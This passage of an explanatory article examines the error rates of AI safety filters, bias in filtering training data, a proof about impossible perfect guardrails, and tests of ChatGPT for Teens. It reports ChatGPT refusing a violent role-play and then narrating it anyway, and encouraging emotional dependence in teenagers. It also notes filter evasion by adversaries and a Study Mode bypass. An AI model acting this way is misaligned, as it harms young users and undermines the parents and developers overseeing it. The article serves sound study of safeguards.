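Scores can also help decide which items a person should check. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Qwen2.5 32B was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. For OLMo 2, the error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence. Having people review half of all items may be practical for a small forum, but hardly for a chatbot service.

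### One filter under two policies

Letting an item through can be an error under one policy and correct under another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a filter that handles this by adding a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". The filter treats controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

To find controversial examples, the developers split their training data in half. On each half, they trained a strict filter and a lenient one by varying the proportion of safe and unsafe examples. They then ran both filters on the other half and labelled the items that the filters classified differently as controversial.

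The largest version of Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the user requests in the Aegis test set. On OpenAI's moderation test set, loose mode scored higher, with 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. The order reversed because the people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what was objectionable, not because the filter's understanding of the text had changed.

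The label is useful, but it inflates the reported result. The report gives an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English sets of requests, using whichever mode did better on each set. If either mode is used for all seven sets, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older filter called PolyGuard. A developer who knows their policy can choose the right mode in advance, but someone with a new policy may have to test both.

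### Languages and local taboos

Filters trained mainly on English can fail badly in other languages. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, translated five English test sets into Arabic. The average F1 score of one filter, WildGuard, fell from 86 to 57, and MD-Judge's fell from 85 to 29. Llama Guard 3 lost only 5 points, probably because its underlying model handles more languages. The gap is avoidable, since the researchers' own filter, trained on both languages, scored 84 in English and 82 in Arabic with only 2 billion parameters.

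Tasawong and colleagues tested filters in seven languages of Southeast Asia, using machine translations of English items that bilingual speakers had corrected. They scored the filters from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds. The filters scored 5 to 6 points lower on average than in English, and did worst in Tamil and Burmese. Language can also affect which election questions a chatbot blocks.

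The same team found a much larger drop when a request concerned local taboos. The team listed things people should not do in each country, then wrote requests for articles or instructions encouraging people to do them. The average score on these requests was about 36 points lower than on general ones, in English as well as in the local languages, so translation was not the main problem. Requests that merely mentioned a local festival, landmark or politician caused little trouble as long as the intention was clear.

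Part of the 36-point drop may come from the method. The score tends to be lower when fewer items in a set are harmful, and the taboo set contained many requests that the researchers classed as "sensitive" and counted as safe. For chatbots' answers, where the researchers counted sensitive items as harmful, the drop was about 21 points.

Telling a model to consider local norms helped only if the model had learned about them. The instruction raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points on requests in the local languages, but slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

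### Reclaimed slurs

The slur in the radiator thread would be abuse in almost any setting, but members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them and use it among themselves with affection or pride. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether filters can tell the two uses apart, using 300 social media posts that each contained the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

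The audit covered four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and the older Perspective API. It measured their agreement with the community's majority by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, on which almost every system did worse than chance. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right for 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that, after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt.

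WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of the word as harmful, along with nearly every hostile use, so in effect it was detecting the word itself. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots rather than posts among friends, but platforms reuse such filters for other purposes.

Explaining how reclaimed uses of slurs differ from hostile ones helped some systems and harmed others. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy exempting reclaimed uses, its F1 for finding them rose from 45 to 64. But much of the improvement came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, since the sentence lowered the scores ShieldGemma gave reclaimed posts by 0.13 on average and hostile posts by 0.06.

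The comparison put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the community members assumed that the author belonged to the group, and the models' basic prompt did not mention this. But a filter on a real platform usually lacks this information too, so the low agreement still suggests that it would perform poorly there.

### Which groups lose text from the corpus

Such mistakes can also remove text about particular groups before training. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data. They found eight approaches to harmful text, but no mention of any approach in the reports for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

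They then ran seven filters on English pages from an August 2024 Common Crawl release. A program found the people named on those pages and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter would remove:

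| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, by likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
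| Quality, by likeness to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and the two classifiers other than Perspective removed more mentions of women than of men. Some of these removals were probably what the developer wanted, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was "pornographic actor". Others were plainly mistakes. One of the five most frequent matches for the hate word list was the phrase "married to".

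The quality filters had the opposite effect and removed far more text. If a developer used both the Reddit-based quality filter and the sexual word list, and the two acted independently, women's share of all mentions would rise from 21% to about 24%. The safety filters may therefore hurt the representation of women less than their removal rates suggest, at least in a pipeline that also selects for quality. They could still change the kind of text about women that remains.

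The filters also often flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The Reddit-based quality filter removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those the safety filters flagged, which fits Luccioni and Viviano's finding that selecting for quality does little to remove hate speech.

### What two annotators would have kept

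A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared filters used on training data with filters used on a chatbot's answers. It tested four training-data filters (the two word lists and two classifiers) and three output filters (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard) on sentences from the web that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Two people read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the output filters flagged.

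These figures do not mean that filters are wrong nine times out of ten, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and at least one system has to be wrong about each. The annotators also used a different criterion from the filters, weighing the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it. A sentence may be worth keeping in a training corpus even if nobody would want a chatbot to say it.

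Both annotators were linguistics students, and they agreed on 85% of the sentences. Because each wanted to keep most of the text, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Their reasons also varied. The study's categories include 41 sentences marked for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 marked for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. Both categories contained advertisements for sexual services.

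The audit also found large differences between groups. Llama Guard 3 flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. The rates were 38.1% for transgender people and 21.5% for cisgender people. The most extreme result was for people from Central America, a United Nations region that includes Mexico. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the sentences mentioning them, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9%, compared with its rate of 26.2% for all other regions combined.

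The sample explains much of this. The rates cover only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, and the sexual word list had flagged 99.3% of the Central American ones because they contained a word such as "porn" or "nude". Suppose 10,000 web sentences mention a nationality and the training-data filters flag 100 of them, mostly pornographic advertisements. If Llama Guard 3 also flags 96 of those 100, the method gives a rate of 96%, even though Llama Guard 3 might accept nearly all of the other 9,900.

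The researchers report that 9,975 sentences mentioned any of seventeen regions, but not how many mentioned Central Americans. That number cannot have been much smaller than 400, because the hate word list flagged 0.2% of the sentences about Central Americans, and even one flagged sentence in a smaller group would round to a higher percentage. But the margins of error were calculated as if every sentence were independent, and a few websites could have supplied hundreds of nearly identical ones.

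The 95.9% figure therefore largely reflects the sexual text in which Central Americans appear, and it provides very little evidence of how filters treat an ordinary article on Mexico or Honduras. The finding about women is better supported, because the 2025 survey found a result in the same direction when it counted all mentions, flagged or not.

### Why the text is often not enough

In most of the hard cases above, the words alone do not determine whether the material is objectionable. Suppose that a sentence is abuse in 60% of its uses and a joke between friends in the other 40%. A filter given only the sentence has to treat all of these uses alike, so it will be wrong in at least 40% of them, however well its developer has trained it. This limit is separate from the mathematical proofs that no filter can be perfect.

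Quotation causes the same problem. A historian, a victim giving evidence and an opponent of a racist may all repeat the racist's exact words. Mendu and colleagues' detector had difficulty with news reports for this reason. This is also the kind of writing about hatred that a filter is most likely to process, since people who discuss a slur have to identify it somehow.

Giving a filter more context can help, but it can also cause errors. Tasawong and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on chatbots' answers with and without the user's request. Hiding the request reduced false alarms on safe answers to harmful requests from 4% to 1%. But the filter also accepted more of the harmful answers, up from 16% to 26%, even where it had recognised the request itself as harmful. When an innocent request had led to a harmful answer, the filter misjudged the pair more than 99% of the time, often by accepting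 both. It seems to have relied heavily on the request when judging the answer.

Irony and exaggeration confuse the people who label test sets as well as the filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a new multilingual filter, reviews 1,420 apparent errors on English items. The developers concluded that the label was wrong in 51.5% of these cases and the filter in 45.6%, with the rest open to dispute. Among the apparent misses, where the filter had passed items labelled harmful, they judged 77% of the labels wrong. The mislabelled items included obvious exaggeration, harmless jokes about social groups and requests to rephrase a sentence.

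By contrast, only 3% of the apparent false alarms were due to wrong labels. Filters may therefore miss less than the published figures indicate, while most of their apparent false alarms are real errors. However, the developers were judging their own product, and they reviewed only the items where the filter's output differed from the label, so they did not recheck jokes that both had misclassified.

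Sometimes there is no correct label. Fatehkia and colleagues asked three bilingual annotators to rate, from 1 to 5, how well chatbots' answers fitted Arab social norms. On average, each annotator's rating differed by 0.80 points from the mean of the other two, and the researchers' best filter differed by 0.79 from the annotators' mean. The filter was about as close to the annotators' judgement as they were to each other's, so a smaller difference would mostly mean that it had learned those three people's tastes.

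The largest differences were over questions that are debatable in any society, invented claims in the answers, and factual questions that made annotators uncomfortable. A few were labelling mistakes. In Southeast Asia, Tasawong and colleagues likewise found more disagreement over cultural matters than over general ones. For instance, annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe.

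The three systems that Tasawong and colleagues examined tended to rate disputed cases as clearly safe or clearly harmful, rather than giving them the middling scores one could expect from a good filter. A developer who sent only cases with middling scores to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of the most disputed ones.

### How far newer filters have improved

Newer filters are usually, but not always, better. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares several filters on seven English datasets of chatbot answers. ShieldGemma 9B had an average F1 of 62.2, Llama Guard 3 had 70.7 and WildGuard had 79.9. All three date from 2024. Meta's newer Llama Guard 4 scored 67.5, below Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard scored about 83.6 in strict mode, roughly 4 points above WildGuard.

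Automatic filters can wrongly flag a large share of harmless content. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new processor for running language models, also compares its developer's output filters with public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. Two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard each flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the harmless content. The developer's larger filter flagged 9.8% and was within a point of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at detecting harm. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8% of the harmless content, but its F1 score in English was 13 to 15 points lower.

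The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has a reported false-alarm rate of 4.3%. A filter small enough to check every answer with little computation can thus match or beat the large general-purpose models of 2024. If a chatbot's ordinary answers were as hard to classify as the benchmark's, the filter would still wrongly block about 43,000 per million. Ordinary answers are almost certainly easier, and at Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate on everyday tasks, a filter would wrongly block only about 700 per million.

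*Exstill* and *HaloGuard 1.0* are both developers' accounts of their own filters, and they use different test items, so their percentages can't be used to rank the filters. The public comparisons also leave out the private filters that protect the leading chatbots. To measure how often those filters are right, their developers would have to have several people with different backgrounds label a random sample of real answers, both blocked and unblocked. If 0.1% of answers were objectionable, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten such answers, so measuring the miss rate with any precision would take a sample of hundreds of thousands.

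## What mathematics says about perfect filters

Every filter in the tests above made mistakes, and better engineering will presumably remove some of them. But *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for certain policies, no filter can avoid mistakes altogether. The theorem depends on an assumption that no real chatbot meets, so it is easy to overstate.

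### The theorem and its proof

Amer and his co-authors treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, where an output can be any finite string of characters. A perfect filter blocks every output in the set and passes all the others, so it has no misses and no false alarms. A filter can trivially avoid misses by blocking everything, or false alarms by passing everything.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any string, whether the policy forbids it. The algorithm may be very slow, but it must always finish. According to the theorem, if a model can produce every finite string, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

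One direction of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. For the other direction, suppose somebody has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a particular string is forbidden. They run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible setting of its random choices, until it produces that string, which it must eventually do because it can produce every string. They then give the prompt and the string to the filter and read its verdict. The search and the filter together are an algorithm that decides the policy.

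If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, adding a finite list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible. So a filter that avoids one kind of mistake entirely, whether misses or false alarms, must make infinitely many of the other.

The same limit applies to every kind of filter, including a language model. A filter that makes random choices will be wrong at least half the time on some output. Building the safeguard into the model doesn't fully solve the problem either. For some policies, no algorithm can list all the permitted outputs, so a model that produces only permitted outputs will leave out infinitely many of them.

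### Banned phrases, truth and effects

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can read the text once and check whether any of them occurs. The rule can also use a little context, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word follows it.

A perfect filter for the policy "never print this slur" is therefore easy to build. Under that policy, even blocking a newspaper article on the slur's history is correct. It would be a false alarm only if the developer's real aim was to stop abuse.

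Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no algorithm can sort all statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers into true and false. A policy that forbids every false statement of this kind, and no true one, is therefore undecidable. Narrower policies on truth can be decidable. For example, an algorithm can check every statement that involves only addition, and a filter for wrong train times needs only a correct timetable.

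A similar problem affects policies about what programs do. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete the user's files, and somebody asks a chatbot for a program that runs another program first and deletes the files only if that one finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it deletes files. If the policy forbids only programs that delete files within their first million steps, a checker can decide every case by running each program for a million steps and watching.

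Text can also do harm through the person who reads it. The theorem extends to an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No human reader can do this, and Amer and colleagues write that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion." It does not show, for instance, that a filter must fail to recognise incitement to violence.

For programs, a monitor can avoid the problem by watching a program's actions as it runs and stopping it just before a forbidden one. This works perfectly if the developer can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop each of them. It could protect files from an AI agent, but it does little about hate speech from a chatbot, because the harmful action is showing the text to the user and a filter still has to judge the text first.

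### Why the theorem doesn't explain everyday errors

Amer and colleagues point out that, in principle, a perfect filter exists for any real chatbot and any policy that specifies a set of forbidden outputs. Real chatbots have a maximum output length, so they can produce only a finite number of outputs, and a program could check each one against a finite list of forbidden ones.

Nobody could write out such a list, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of just 100 tokens. A short rule might replace the list, but for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every maximum length. This doesn't settle whether a perfect filter for one particular chatbot would be hard to find or need a lot of computation to run.

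The number of strings that a filter gets wrong is also a poor guide to how often it errs in use. A filter that errs only on answers longer than a million words is wrong about infinitely many strings, but it would never make a mistake on a service that limits answers to ten thousand words.

The same holds for any pattern of use, because some finite set of outputs accounts for more than, say, 99.9% of what a model writes. A filter that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the model's answers. Correctly labeling the set first may be impractical, but the example shows that the theorem puts no lower limit on a filter's average error.

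The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfect filtering, but it does not explain why WildGuard flags friendly uses of a slur. Missing context, the examples a filter learned from and the choice of cut-off are more likely causes of such errors. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) is generally pessimistic about guarantees for AI systems, but also cautions that worst-case results do not imply that every restricted case is hard.

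A low average error doesn't protect against people who are trying to get forbidden outputs, however. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit for the harm they cause:

expected harm per request ≥ share of requests from adversaries × their success rate × harm per success

If one request in 1,000 comes from an adversary and one in five of these succeeds, a million requests will include 200 successful attacks. If each does 19 units of harm, the figure used for a miss in the children's app described earlier, the total harm will be at least 3,800 units. This is true even if the policy is decidable and the filter is almost always right about ordinary answers.

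### Related results

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that filtering by meaning can be undecidable, but conceded that this argument "does not technically apply" to real systems, whose inputs and outputs are bounded. They also gave a separate argument for bounded outputs, in which whether a text is forbidden depends partly on what its reader knows.

A perfect filter may also exist but take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have no efficient external filter. They concede that the models in their proof may be contrived.

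Another recent proof, by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition ...* (2026). A fixed filter could still work well on ordinary requests.

### Policies that nobody has fully specified

The decidability theorem applies only to a given set of forbidden outputs. A policy such as "nothing offensive" does not supply one, because people have not agreed on which outputs are offensive. Until somebody specifies the set, it is unclear which of a filter's decisions are mistakes.

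Hate speech is narrower than offensiveness, but there is "no universal definition of hate speech under international human rights law", according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's working definition covers attacks on people for their religion but not statements about religious leaders or tenets of faith. A crude joke about a religion's founder might therefore fall outside the definition and still offend millions of people.

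Unlike undecidability, this kind of disagreement puts a lower limit on a filter's errors in everyday use. If two people disagree about 10% of a chatbot's answers, any filter will contradict one of them on each of those answers. The filter's error rate by one person's judgment plus its error rate by the other's must therefore be at least 10%.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure how far a written policy is from specifying a single set. They ask a varied group of raters whether the policy permits each of several cases, and compute for each case

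disagreement = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the raters' average judgement, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted". The result is 0 if all the raters are sure and agree, 0.84 if seven out of ten say "permitted" and the rest "prohibited", and 1 if they split evenly. The policy's ambiguity is the average of these results over all the cases. A score of 0 would mean that these raters agreed on every case, although another group might judge some cases differently.

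Written rules for AI systems can be ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. One of them forbids responses that are "harmful or offensive to any non-western cultural tradition". Five open models judged whether answers from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the cases.

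This disagreement sounds worse than it is, because a different verdict from one model is enough to break unanimity. If each of the five models independently gave the less common verdict only 13% of the time, they would still disagree in about half of the cases. Some of the disagreement may reflect the models' mistakes rather than the wording of the rules. But the wording evidently mattered, since verdicts became more consistent when the rules were rewritten. Instructions on how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly or broadly, also made verdicts more consistent.

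Better policy wording cannot resolve every disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by labelling mistakes, ambiguous policies and differences in values. The last kind would remain even if everybody understood the policy perfectly. Values also change over time, and Großmann adds that widespread use of AI may shift the norms by which people judge it.

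A developer can choose which outputs to forbid. The theorem then applies to that set, but a filter that blocked exactly those outputs would still seem wrong to users who would have chosen differently. Some philosophers suggest settling such differences through a fair process instead of looking for shared values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

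Vagueness can also be useful, because it lets a rule cover cases that its writers did not foresee. Dong and colleagues studied two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, although many people believe that vagueness helps opponents agree on a text.

### Stating how much error is acceptable

Checking a chatbot's outputs generally cannot guarantee that it will never produce some kind of harmful meaning. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules against such outputs as tolerated error rates. The policy would specify which errors are acceptable and how often, for what use and against what adversary, and who reviews the filter's mistakes. They present this as advice that goes beyond the mathematics, which cannot determine which errors a developer should accept.

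A rule for filtering a homework app's answers might allow abusive language in at most one in 10,000 answers to ordinary pupils' questions, as judged by a majority of five trained reviewers. It might also allow the filter to block at most one acceptable answer in 200, and set a separate limit for answers to pupils who try to provoke abuse.

Anyone can then test whether the app complies. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen answers and find no abuse, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 answers with no abuse. Naming the reviewers also specifies who decides what counts as abuse, which a percentage alone would not.

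Some regulators already use numerical limits. The Chinese State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks before any further processing. Developers must also reject any data source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". A 90% pass mark would be lax for everyday questions but demanding for adversarial ones, so it is hard to interpret without a description of the test questions.

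According to the European Commission, European Union rules have required online services since February 2024 to report at least once a year on their content moderation, including the error rate of their automated systems.

Amer and colleagues argue that blocking content can be dangerous, because it may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. They are responding to the objection that some harms are too serious to tolerate any misses. A developer could avoid every miss on self-harm by blocking all mention of the subject, but the filter would then also block suicide prevention advice.

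## What tests and incidents show about younger users

Most of the filters described so far assess a text without information about its reader, but material that suits adults may not suit a thirteen-year-old. Failing to block harmful text may also do more damage when the reader is a child, so blocking is justified at a lower probability of harm. The developer often has to guess the user's age, because a child can type any birth date.

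An output filter that checks one answer at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. It would have no reason to block the calorie count of a banana, but two hundred such answers could harm a girl who has mentioned fainting after practice. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with questions a teenager might ask. OpenAI replied that conversations can begin harmlessly and then "shift into more sensitive territory", according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes a similar weakness in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions, including ongoing anxiety and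 depression.

Long conversations also give single errors more chances to occur. If each answer independently had a 0.1% chance of being objectionable, a session of 400 answers would contain at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

### How much more a miss costs

The claim that the same answer does more harm to a teenager than to an adult rests mainly on developmental reasoning and surveys. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advises the institute that ran the test. She argues that teenagers are at a stage when feeling understood and belonging are "powerfully rewarding". An agreeable chatbot that is always available can therefore easily compete with friends and family.

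Surveys show that many young people use chatbots and some trust them a lot. In a 2026 survey, two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. Earlier research by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, according to the radio station KPUG 1170. In another Common Sense Media survey, a third of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen to have a serious conversation with the companion instead of a real person. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that this figure does not measure ChatGPT use.

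Trust and heavy use do not establish harm, though, and none of this research compares how the same answers affect teenagers and adults. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide, but these are only allegations, and not all of them concern minors. A better study would randomly assign families to different chatbot settings and follow them for some months. For now, it is reasonable to believe that a harmful answer that gets past a filter does more damage to a fourteen-year-old than to an adult, but this evidence does not show how much more.

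### What ChatGPT for Teens blocked and what it let through

The most detailed recent test concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger default protections against material on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex, along with new tools for parents. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for teenagers' accounts, rather than a separate model. So where teenagers and adults get different answers from the same model, these outer layers cause the difference, not the training data.

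Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts for five weeks before the launch, then repeated many of the same prompts afterward. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them after the launch. The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the protections worked.

The results on objectionable content were better than that rating suggests. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, and it generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. Clinicians who reviewed its answers to teenagers in crisis judged much of the content sound. In one sequence about an eating disorder, it declined to name a minimum number of calories, identified near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as signs of danger, and repeatedly advised the girl to tell her mother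 and see a paediatrician.

Violent role-play got through more easily. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid it in the first person, even when it isn't graphic. When a tester asked ChatGPT to play out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it refused, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence. The limit on romantic role-play was also inconsistent. ChatGPT didn't play along with "I want to kiss you", but it answered "Are you cheating on me?" in the role of a partner.

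These outputs come partly from the user's request and probably also from the training data, since a model trained on a lot of fiction can continue a hostage scene or a lovers' quarrel from a single line. Post-training seems to have suppressed such continuations when the opening line is obvious but not when it is indirect. This remains an inference because outsiders cannot test the base model.

ChatGPT also kept talking like a friend after OpenAI published a stricter rule that it should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Common Sense Media put 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects to accounts registered as 13 and 17, before and after the launch, and most of the answers were functionally identical. ChatGPT still gave its favourite colour as "probably deep blue". When a tester wrote that their friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT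 too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." People on the web have favourite colours and reassure each other, so imitation could explain the style, but so could post-training that rewards warmth.

### Crisis referrals

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. These are the shares of ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

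| What the answer contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Common Sense Media's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the fourth row. ChatGPT had missed nearly as many before the launch. The difference of three percentage points, or about six answers, could easily be chance.

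The fall in hotline referrals is larger, at about 20 answers. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Testers also saw ChatGPT offer a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. The group worries that a teenager who sees many needless referrals will stop reading them.

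Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's answers to the crisis prompts asked at least one question, typically whether the teenager was safe or feeling faint. Afterwards, 13% did. The answers also became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

An output filter that can only block text would not add a missing hotline number. The training data also doesn't plausibly explain why the number disappeared from answers about depression within a few weeks. A change in OpenAI's instructions or post-training is a more likely cause. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, in which case the new teen settings might not be the cause.

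OpenAI disputes the testers' findings. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that its larger-scale data shows ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to under-18s over the period. Both findings could be right, because real users ask about a different mix of subjects from the testers, and the number of hotlines displayed would also rise if ChatGPT offered more of them to people who didn't need one.

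The test has other limits. The group did not measure how well its raters agreed, used accounts only in the San Francisco Bay Area, and left out voice conversations and image generation. Its prompts were deliberately difficult, so its percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children but also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It's hard to say whether those interests affected the results, or in which direction.

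### Parental alerts and homework help

Two of the most widely reported failures do not involve objectionable output. One concerns the alerts OpenAI sends to a linked parent when its systems detect a serious risk in a teenager's conversations.

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's. They played four invented teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, with explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. No alert arrived within OpenAI's one-hour target. In the main tests, which ran for weeks, the group received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those subjects.

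Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is. OpenAI's simpler explanation was that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Common Sense Media checked and found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer, and it stood by its conclusion. Fowler says the failures continued "well beyond that window".

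The accounts that produced the four alerts had both a long history and a long-standing link, so the results don't show which of the two explanations is right. A better test would link new accounts, wait a day, and then start the conversations. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who links a child's account during a bad evening may wrongly believe that the alerts are already working.

The homework findings are less disputed. Study Mode is meant to guide pupils with hints, and parents can set Study Hours during which new chats start in that mode. A pupil could leave it by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT did the homework in all 80 runs, although it displayed a reminder suggesting the mode in 91% of them. Before the launch, it had done the homework about 80% of the time. OpenAI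 confirmed to Fried that pupils can leave Study Mode by design, saying it had made Study Hours a flexible aid after consulting teenagers and education experts.

A model gives worked solutions to Pythagoras problems because its developer's policy allows it, and parents may reasonably disagree with that policy. The solutions themselves are not objectionable material, and deleting geometry from the training data would be an absurd way to prevent them.

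### Meta's rules, Grok's images and a talking bear

An earlier scandal also came from policy. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots permitted romantic or "sensual" conversations with children, within limits. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The document alone does not show how often such conversations took place. But a filter that enforced the rules perfectly would have let them through, and cleaning the training data would not have changed the rules.

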